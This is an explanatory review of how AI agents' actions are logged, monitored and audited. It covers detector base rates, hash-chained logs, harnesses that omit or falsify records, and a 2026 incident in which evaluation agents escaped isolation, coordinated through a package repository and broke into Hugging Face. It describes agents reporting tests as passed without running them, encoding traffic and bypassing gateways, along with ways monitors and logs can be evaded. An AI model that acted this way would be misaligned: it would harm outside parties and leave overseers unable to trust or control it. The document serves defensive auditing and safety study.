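Zavrak cites an earlier detector with a false alarm rate of 66.7% on OpenTelemetry traces and lists it as a tree method. But the original paper, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025), describes a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained further on security data. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly. It then classified 30 traces, 15 harmless and 15 malicious, as benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 10 of the harmless traces malicious, hence the 66.7%, along with 9 of the malicious ones. It labelled the other 11 suspicious. With only 15 harmless traces, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 42% to 85%, but the model clearly couldn't tell the two groups apart in this test.

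In one of the harmless traces, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it as a report, and the model classified this as data theft. Del Rosario blames the training data, of which, by the paper's estimate, about 90% concerned attacks. The totals were all unchanged with a longer prompt that explained that most business workflows are harmless and gave examples.

XGBoost's 7.1% looks far better, but attacks made up 86% of the RAS-Eval sessions. On a data set with that balance, almost 99% of its alarms would be real. In an ordinary office, attacks should be a tiny fraction of sessions, and the same detector would then raise mostly false alarms. If *b* is the share of sessions that are bad, *d* the share of bad sessions the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then:

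```text
share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)
```

Suppose 100 of an organisation's million sessions are bad, and a detector catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take one person about 1,680 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

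| Bad sessions caught | False alarm rate | Alarms per million sessions | Share that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 92.7% (XGBoost on RAS-Eval) | 7.1% | 71,086 | 0.13% |
| 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,099 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 190 | 47% |

Lowering the false alarm rate greatly increases the share of alarms that are correct, while catching every attack barely changes it. The assumed proportion of bad sessions matters just as much, and no one has published a reliable figure for deployed agents. If 1,000 of the million sessions were bad, about 8% of the alarms from the detector with the 1% false alarm rate would be correct.

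In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy to computer networks. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the thing it detects is. In the paper's example, a small office produces a million audit records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson also cites studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggest that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

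A benchmark of this size can't show that a detector meets such a standard. A fifth of RAS-Eval's harmless sessions is about 121. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 2.5%, by the rule of three. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

Detectors are also harder to train when attacks are rare. On RAS-Eval, a graph network reached an AUROC of 0.800 with labels for only 10% of the training sessions, and Zavrak concludes that an organisation could start with modest labelling effort. But that 10% is a few hundred sessions, most of them attacks. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, an organisation that labels 350 sessions at random has a 97% chance of finding no attacks. It would have to stage some, and the detector might learn to recognise signs of the staging. In Zavrak's tests, training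 first on unlabelled harmless sessions gave no reliable advantage.

Scoring fewer sessions is more promising. Del Rosario suggests using simple rules to pick out risky operations, such as calls to outside networks, and running the detector only on those. Suppose 20,000 of the million sessions both read personnel files and send something outside the organisation, and 80 of the 100 bad sessions are among them. The detector with the 1% rate would raise 271 alarms, of which 72 (27%) would be real. But it would miss the 20 bad sessions outside this group and eight within it. The initial selection needs only metadata, if the log records whether a recipient was external.

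### Attacks made of permitted calls

A thief who controls a banking agent could check the balance, list the payees, add a new payee and transfer the money. The agent may have permission for each call, and none looks odd alone. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks built from such harmless-looking steps succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.1.

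In the banking example, the order of the calls is most of the evidence. Zavrak's results don't show how to catch attacks like this. Call order added little to detection on RAS-Eval, but the attacks there consist of altered text, which a detector can find without knowing the order.

ChainWatch is a design for scoring sequences of tool calls. A program between the agent and its tool servers would describe each call with 20 numbers, covering the kind of action, the sensitivity of the arguments, the flow of data, the timing and any warning signs in the response. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a series of unobserved states, would then assign each call to one of six attack stages based on these numbers and how likely each stage is to follow another. The stages are reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, spreading to other systems, and sending data out.

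Five rules would check the stages over the last ten calls. One raises a warning if the session jumps ahead by two or more stages. Another blocks a call that sends out data if the agent read that data at a high stage within the previous five calls. Narayan and colleagues trace the bank theft through these rules by hand. The third call triggers the warning because it adds a payee, which is at stage 4, right after the agent lists the payees, which is at stage 2. In their trace, the blocking rule then stops the transfer, but this seems to conflict with the rule's definition, since the only reads in the sequence are at the two lowest stages.

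Nobody has built the system, so it has no measured detection or false alarm rate. Narayan and colleagues trace five attacks but no harmless sessions. They say no existing benchmark has suitable labelled sequences, although ATBench contains sessions in which a risk planted early takes effect several turns later.

False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty. All six of the model's states are stages of an attack, so it must assign even an innocent call to one of them. A customer who asks the agent to pay a new plumber would produce the same four calls as the thief. Agents also read, process and send out data to produce weekly reports, and Del Rosario's detector mistook that pattern for theft. An attacker could get past the five-call limit by inserting six harmless calls between the read and the transfer. Narayan and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the limit.

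### What network sensors make of the traffic

Many organisations already monitor their networks for malware, using sensors that also pick up traffic between agents and remote tool servers. Malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals, which is called beaconing, and agents can produce similar machine-paced traffic. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) tested whether agent traffic would trigger these sensors.

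The test used artificial traffic with eleven patterns of timing and size, including ordinary browsing, simulated malware and several kinds of MCP activity. Suricata, a program that compares traffic with known signs of attack, had 44,236 active rules and raised no useful alerts about the MCP traffic. The traffic generator had left out a header, which triggered a few alerts on unencrypted traffic. RITA, which scores connections from 0 to 1 for beaconing, gave every pattern 0.0.

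RITA also gave 0.0 to the simulated malware, because each 60-second run had too few connections for it to calculate a score. The test therefore had no case in which RITA detected malware. The MCP traffic came from the same generator in runs of the same length, so a shortage of connections could explain its zeros too. Sohail nevertheless interprets them as a real gap in detection, arguing that agents pause irregularly while the model generates output. The Suricata result suggests that ordinary MCP traffic won't cause many false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the rules would miss, because none of the eleven patterns was defined by a malicious tool call.

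When traffic is encrypted, a sensor can observe addresses, sizes and timing, but not tool names. If the organisation decrypts the traffic for inspection, the sensor can read the tool names and arguments, but it still needs rules written for them. Sohail proposes such rules, and a label in the opening exchange of an encrypted connection that would identify the traffic as an agent's.

### Outside attacks and the agent's own purpose

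An outside attack often leaves the attacker's words in the log, either as an instruction in a tool's response or as an altered argument in a call. When an agent exceeds its authority without outside influence, as in the pay dispute, the log contains genuine responses and arguments the agent chose itself.

RAS-Eval can't show whether a detector would notice this kind of misconduct, because it labels every session without an attack as harmless, whatever the agent did. ATBench does include failures that begin with the agent's own reasoning. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the source of the risk in each unsafe session from eight categories, and it was right 33.6% of the time. It picked the correct kind of failure from 14 options 13.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 did this poorly even with complete conversations, which contain much more than a gateway's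 log. An investigator may therefore learn from an alarm which session to read, but not whether to blame the user, the model or a tool server.

A call record shows what the agent did, but any purpose has to be inferred from other evidence, starting with the user's request. Wang and colleagues' survey treats reasoning as a separate kind of information, which a log contains only if it includes plans or explanations that the agent produced. Such an explanation can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice, but a deceptive agent could write a false one. Even fuller records may not be enough to establish purpose. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors detected sabotage in research transcripts with an AUROC of only 0.588, which is not reliably better than guessing.

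## Whether a log can be trusted to be complete

Detectors can score only the calls that reach the log. If the harness never recorded an assistant's email to an outside adviser, even a perfect detector would miss it, and the usage counts and error rates would look normal too. Anyone who relies on a log to show that something did not happen therefore needs a reason to believe the log is complete.

### Three verdicts on a claim

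Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent in March. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until the firm has fixed four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If the claim is that every action complied with a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

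- Contradicted: the records prove that an action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records include every such action, and each one complied.
- Undecidable: neither of the above holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

An auditor who has only the agent's own log can never reach the second verdict. Suppose the log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two emails in March, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a rule that never makes a mistake must return "undecidable". Zhao calls this the same-records lemma.

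The lemma implies that claims about agents are much easier to refute than to support. One proven exception refutes a claim. Supporting it requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. A thousand compliant entries in the agent's log don't provide that evidence, because the agent could have sent one more email and left it out. The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's side recorded an approval, or if the independent record leaves out the recipient, the records could be the same even if nobody approved that email.

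Even proving a violation can require a complete record. If a policy requires approval for an email, an auditor needs a full list of approvals to prove that the email had none. A policy that banned all email to a particular address would be easier to enforce, since one authentic delivery record would prove a violation.

These proofs are about certainty, and Zhao leaves out the sampling and tolerance for small errors that financial auditors also use. A firm needs to meet this strict standard if it makes claims with "every" or "never", but an engineer comparing this week's timeouts with last week's does not.

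### Four emails and three log entries

In Zhao's hypothetical case, a firm requires a permission, called a grant, for each external email with an attachment. A person approves the grant on the authorization server, and it must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent logs what it sends, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

An auditor can learn from the agent's configuration that the agent can email any domain and has an approval step. But the configuration doesn't record the emails the agent sent, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the March claim is true.

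All three records agree about an email on 4 March. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient, with a matching hash it had computed itself. This email complied, but the claim covers the whole month. The email to the press address had a chat confirmation but no grant, so it contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete. The firm lost the server's log for one hour, so it is impossible to tell whether the email from that hour complied.

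The last piece of evidence is an agent log that is signed and hash-chained and passes every technical check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email either.

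Zhao returns "undecidable" for the fourth email, rather than "violation", because people share the account with the agent, so the delivery record doesn't prove that the agent sent it. The auditor might have been able to tell if the gateway had recorded which program connected to it. A separate account for the agent would also help identify the sender.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

Zhao's model makes four main assumptions, and each can fail in a real deployment.

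Agents sometimes report work they didn't do, and a faulty or dishonest harness could log it, so the assumption that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them doesn't always hold. The assumption that independent log writers accurately record whatever passes through them can also fail, because a gateway can lose its latest records in a crash.

The model also depends on the audited party being unable to alter the independent records. In a small company, the same two engineers may run the agent, the gateway and the log store. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a product by their company, Aurite AI, that signs each record. They acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again. Someone who had kept an earlier export could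 prove the change, but the product couldn't prevent it.

The model relies on an approval under a signed-in account coming from the account's holder, but an agent working in the user's browser might be able to click the approval button itself.

The proofs show that an auditor can't support some claims even when the independent writers are accurate, and this still holds when those writers are less reliable. The result that one exception refutes a claim depends more on their accuracy, because a missing record of a grant or a false record of an email could make a compliant agent appear to have broken the rules.

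### Hash chains

Many products advertise tamper-evident logs, which usually rely on a hash chain. It works in three steps:

1. The software writes the first record and computes its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second record, hashes the second record with the copied hash included, and continues in the same way.
3. A checker later recomputes every hash and compares it with the copy in the next record.

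If someone changes the recipient in the second record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the third. The chain therefore protects the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. But suppose an agent sends four emails and its harness never records the third:

```text
Emails sent:    1    2    3    4
Records:        1 →  2   →    4
```

The harness copies the hash of the record for email 2 into the record for email 4, so every link verifies even though email 3 is missing from the log. Zhao proves more generally that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries can't justify the verdict "supported", because an unlogged email changes none of them.

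A basic hash chain can also miss some tampering. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed changes to the final entry because no later record held its hash. They closed this gap by also computing a combined hash for each batch of 100 events.

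Neither method could detect that someone had prepared two versions of the history, each with consistent hashes. Comparing the log with hashes the researchers had published earlier on a blockchain exposed all ten attempts. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, similarly warns that if someone rewrites the whole database of an authorization gateway with a hash-chained log, the change is detectable only if an outside party holds the chain's latest hash.

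These protections add little delay or expense. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for the full system, and estimated that publishing a hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network. But they explicitly exclude completeness from the system's goals. The recorder never receives actions that bypass the gateway.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring groups of agents, adds sequence numbers to make some omissions visible. If a log contains calls 1, 2 and 4, call 3 is missing. This works only if a component outside the agent's control assigns the numbers before anyone can drop a record. A harness that numbers its own entries could omit the third call and label the fourth as call 3. The design also excludes channels that its monitors don't cover.

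An auditor should also ask how much of the log the operator handed over. If the operator exports only the first half of March, every record may pass verification even though half the month is missing. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend that each export state the period it covers and whether it is complete, and that the software mark it incomplete when it can't tell. They report that their own system originally got this wrong.

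Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of agents' records on a scale that runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper evidence or cryptographic protection. Stronger protection would make later changes to a log easier to detect, but the log could still be missing an email that was never recorded.

### What harnesses leave out

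In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding, and cite the relevant lines. The models found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness that wrote it. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. A model from a second vendor also found no framework that met the standard, but the study's human reviewers didn't check this property.

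The researchers then modified the coding harness aider to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a paragraph claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain they had added to aider still verified on all 28 runs because it was computed from the false records.

Another harness, SWE-agent, lost information without any interference. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, and the saved records lacked 37 of them, spread over 19 runs. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the whole reply, asked for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This accounted for 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the researchers couldn't explain the other two.

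If a log omits rejected tool calls, an investigator can't see everything the model tried to do, though the omission doesn't hide a deleted file or a sent email, because the rejected calls never ran. For example, if a model proposed deleting a whole folder and, after that call was rejected, proposed deleting one file, the investigator would find only the milder request.

Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 with omissions or mislabelled text that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent, and the problem was much less common in the other harnesses. Someone reading a single record cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

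### Whether a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers could spot a false record from its text. In each of 115 records, they removed one entry, altered one or added an invented one. They refined their method until a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. The results therefore apply to careful alterations, and clumsy ones might be easier to spot.

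| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Three people read each record for the human panel, and the majority decided the panel's answer. Claude arguably did best, since it caught about half of the altered records with few false alarms. Gemini caught more but wrongly flagged two in five clean records.

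The same models correctly diagnosed the software fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. A convincing account of what went wrong is therefore little evidence that the log it is based on is complete.

Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones. It rejected all 14 with the invented paragraph, but when they asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time. An investigator who uses a model to summarise a log should ask separately whether the log seems reliable, and shouldn't rely much on a yes.

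### Agents' reports on their own work

Many users read only the message that an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these final messages with the tool-call logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message made four claims.

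A short summary has to leave things out, and the method probably understates how complete the reports are. Each claim could match only one action, so "updated the tests" counted as one action even if it took ten edits. The researchers also used only the last message of each session, so a summary the agent wrote after an earlier request didn't count. In a separate test, a language model tried to work out from the report alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken. Its average F1 score was 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

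Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another wrote that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge code into a project, but the log contained no command to create one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common such claims are, because their automatic check was too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims, the model they used as a judge marked 66 as supported, while a human reader marked only 36.

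The reports were also less accurate about the order of events when the agent changed course. They tended to match the log when the agent had followed its original plan, but the further it departed from the plan, the more they resembled the plan instead. The researchers don't interpret this as intentional deception.

The log in this study came from the harness, so it isn't an independent record either. If some harnesses dropped calls as SWE-agent did, the reports would have omitted even more of what the models tried to do.

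### Keeping a second record

Dai and colleagues propose adding a second writer outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. In their version, two programs record to a ledger that the harness can't write to. One relays all traffic between the harness and the model and saves a copy, while the other logs the processes that start and the files that change.

Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and an entry found only in the record was invented or altered.

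For the main test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules in advance and ran three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. They made altered copies of 66 of the resulting records.

| Alteration | Reported |
|---|---:|
| Entry removed | 29 of 30 |
| Entry changed | 16 of 17 |
| Entry invented | 19 of 19 |
| Total | 64 of 66 |

The 95% Wilson interval for the 97% total is about 90% to 99%. The check for invented and changed entries flagged none of the 84 clean records, so by the rule of three its false alarm rate on similar runs could be as high as about 3.5%. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, which were SWE-agent records with missing calls.

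The comparison missed only one changed entry, the output of a final test, which had been altered from "failed" to "passed". The harness never sent that output back to the model, so it wasn't in the copy of the model's traffic.

An organisation setting up such a comparison can expect more false alarms at first, because harnesses legitimately add some text, such as error notices, that the rules have to exempt. In an earlier test, the comparison reported 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After they added exemptions for text they found in those records, it flagged one of the 115.

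The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass the comparison. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the comparison checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version, which mostly let each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, while the original version flagged none of them.

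The ledger needs to record both the model's traffic and the processes that run. In another experiment, the harness changed the output of failing tests before passing it to the model, so the false result appeared in the model's traffic as well as in the harness's record. The ledger's process log still contained the exit codes, the numbers that programs return to report success or failure, and these revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness changed the output.

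A dishonest operator could still rewrite the ledger, but comparing it with the model provider's copy could reveal the changes. The two matched exactly for all 708 calls in the main test. The evidence comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a sandbox, and nobody has shown that the comparison works as well on months of office work.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

A gateway run by a separate team can keep a second log of the calls that pass through it. If the harness sends an email through the gateway but omits it from its own log, the gateway's log will still contain it. But a tool gateway receives much less than the ledger in Dai's experiment.

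A gateway between the harness and the tools doesn't receive the model's replies, so it can't record calls that the harness rejects before running any tool. Such rejections explain 35 of SWE-agent's missing calls, and a gateway would have had no record of them. An organisation that wants to know what its agents attempt also needs a copy of the traffic between the harness and the model, either from its own proxy or from the model provider.

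Some actions also bypass the gateway. A coding agent can edit a file with a tool built into its harness, or use a shell to run almost any program on the machine. It can also start an MCP server on the same computer and exchange messages with it through standard input and output. AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* notes that this produces no network traffic for a gateway to intercept. AuthZed sells an alternative to gateway logging, but its point is correct unless the operator routes local servers through the gateway too.

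If a database password is stored on the agent's machine, the agent could connect to the database directly, bypassing the gateway. The gateway's log would then show no use of the database tool, and an administrator might remove the tool as unused even though the agent could still reach the database.

Kodathala saw agents bypass a gateway in tests of two agent systems. When the built-in shell, file and web tools remained on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never used the gateway. The agents had two ways to do the task and the gateway controlled only one, so they didn't need to break any protection.

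Operators can close many of these routes. They can switch off built-in tools that duplicate those behind the gateway, and block network connections that don't go through it. They can also keep passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a direct request to the database fails without a credential. Dai and colleagues confined their 84 main runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. These measures don't cover an agent that an employee sets up without telling anyone. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that controls can't detect an agent that never connects to them, so an organisation also has to search for agents it doesn't know about.

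### Comparing three logs

An organisation can find many of these gaps by matching the entries in the agent's log against those in the gateway's and backend's logs and explaining any differences. The table shows a hypothetical example for one month of emails.

| Agent log | Gateway log | Mail server log | Emails | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 180 | Normal, if the recipients and attachments match |
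| No | Yes | Yes | 3 | The harness dropped the entry, or another program used the agent's credential |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | The email bypassed the gateway, or the gateway lost the record |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 | The gateway refused the call, or the mail server failed |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | The harness stopped the call, or the agent's entry is false |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | The gateway refused a call that the harness didn't record |
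| No | No | Yes | 5 | The agent connected directly, or a person used its account |

The agent and the mail server each logged 192 emails, but each log is missing eight emails that appear in the other. Comparing totals would not reveal this, so the analyst has to match individual entries.

An analyst also has to match the logs in both directions. Starting from the agent's log and looking up each email in the other two would reveal 12 discrepancies but miss the nine emails that the agent's log doesn't contain. Zhao takes this practice from financial auditing, which treats whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded as separate questions. Starting from the agent's log answers the first, and starting from the other logs helps answer the second.

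A shared call identifier makes it easy to match entries across logs if the harness and the gateway both pass it on. Otherwise, the analyst can match the recipient, the attachment's hash and the approximate time, since clocks may differ by a few seconds. Each entry should match at most one entry in another log. If the agent sent the same file to the same recipient twice and the harness recorded it once, matching both deliveries to that record would hide the missing entry. Automatic retries need separate treatment because two requests at the gateway may correctly produce one email.

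The analyst should first examine the five emails that appear only in the mail server's log, because neither the harness nor the gateway recorded them. Most may be ordinary employee emails if employees also use the account. If only the agent uses it, the analyst should look for a shell command that sent the emails or an exposed password.

The analyst can also use the backend's log to estimate the gateway's coverage rate. Here the gateway recorded 183 of the 192 emails that the server handled, or 95%. This estimate depends on the server's log being complete and accurate. Many backends record changes but not reads, so an agent that copied salary data through a direct connection might leave no entry in any of the three logs. If the suspect is the company that runs the mail server, the server's log is not independent evidence.

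Matching logs against each other cannot count actions that are missing from all of them, but an organisation can test which routes produce such actions. An engineer could have the agent send one harmless email through the gateway, another from the shell and a third through a local server, then check which logs contain each one. If the shell email appears in none of them, nobody can tell whether a claim about every email the agent sent is true until someone closes that route or starts recording it.

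## What incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about logs

An engineer can send test emails along several routes to learn which logs would contain a real one, but most of the evidence on whether anyone would read the entry in time comes from incidents. After an incident, a record may be missing because no system wrote or kept it, or it may exist but have gone unread until later. More logging helps with missing records, but it can make unread ones harder to find.

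The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of the cases below. Most of the important records existed, and OpenAI's staff had investigated related activity two weeks before the attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether its models could exploit known software flaws. The agents ran in isolated environments with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran internally. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents escaped isolation, found credentials exposed on the internet by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into part of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release,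 and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Four sets of records covered these events.

| Record | Who kept it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | OpenAI | Each agent's tool calls, responses and reasoning |
| Stored entries in Artifactory | OpenAI, though the agents wrote the entries | Messages and files that agents left for each other |
| Security alerts | OpenAI's monitoring tools | Network scans and unusual use of accounts |
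| Security and network logs | Hugging Face | The attackers' activity on its systems |

Only the last set belonged to a party outside OpenAI.

### Alerts that people read

OpenAI noticed signs of trouble on at least three occasions before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
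| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the runs that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

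A monitoring tool raised the alert of 27 June, and responders read the record behind it. They traced the alert to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, and still let the evaluation continue. The report doesn't explain why, but in a test of hacking ability, they could easily have mistaken a network scan for the assigned work.

On 5 July the responders repaired the server but didn't recognise the wider problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so better logging wouldn't have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

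The repaired access rules also covered only what investigators had already found. OpenAI removed a credential that many agents shared, blocked the paths the agents had misused and restricted the kinds of request they could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed with HTTP errors. About 35 hours later, an agent succeeded by another route. An engineer who watched only the server's error rate might have mistaken that success for recovery.

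OpenAI's report lists no alert from 11 to 13 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was under way. The alert of 19 July concerned a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The report doesn't mention any use of the sensor credentials, but if the agents had disabled the sensors, later activity could have gone unrecorded.

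### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that a language model helps sort its security data and that a combination of signals revealed the compromise. By then the attackers had spent a weekend moving through the company's internal systems.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. A threshold applied to single events can miss many weak signals from one source that together would justify escalation.

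The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI. Their last recorded action was nearly 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face had cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Some log entries were hard to use because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. Replacing only the credentials from that first search would have left most of the stolen ones valid, but Hugging Face had already begun replacing credentials more broadly as a precaution.

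Hugging Face also used its logs to argue that some things had not happened. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the benchmarks. According to noze, network logs ruled out bulk copying from one internal database. These logs are better evidence than the compromised programs' own logs would be, because network equipment recorded the traffic independently of those programs. However, they would miss any traffic that did not pass through equipment that logged it.

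noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised branches (separate lines of changes) in its source code. OpenAI describes agents that modified a private repository and proposed a change, after which the branch was deleted without being merged. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only the branches that remained. An investigator needs the log of past events, as well as the current state of the repository, to learn whether an agent ever created a branch.

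### Matching the two companies' records

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the companies found they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and its records also contained the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. These details linked the two companies' records, as a shared call identifier would within one organisation.

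Neither company's records had been enough on their own. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't include the attacker's identity, and the company wrote on 16 July that it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI's transcripts showed which model it was and what it was doing, but that information went unread, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, nine days after the first breach and four days after the public disclosure.

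Matching the records by time alone might have failed. The agents also took over a test application on rented servers, which they used as a base. Following Hugging Face's timeline, noze puts the first commands with full control there at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34. If these entries describe the same takeover, as they seem to, the two accounts differ by more than seven hours.

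### What the agents' messages added

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

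The agents sent the messages as ordinary requests to the package repository, with the text in the arguments. A log of metadata alone would have recorded the many requests but not the conversation. The request count would also have been misleading, because most of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of about 6,000 files. The researchers used the transcripts to help trace messages to individual agents.

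The messages showed how the agents organised their work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. In separate call logs, those nine would have appeared to be acting independently, though in similar ways.

The messages also showed why some failures happened. Agents that had little chance of passing their own task sometimes volunteered for experiments that could break it, so that others could learn from the result. An engineer who saw only a crashed run or an unresponsive target in an error log would probably class it as a timeout or a tool fault. The request for a volunteer was on the board, along with pressure to accept in some cases.

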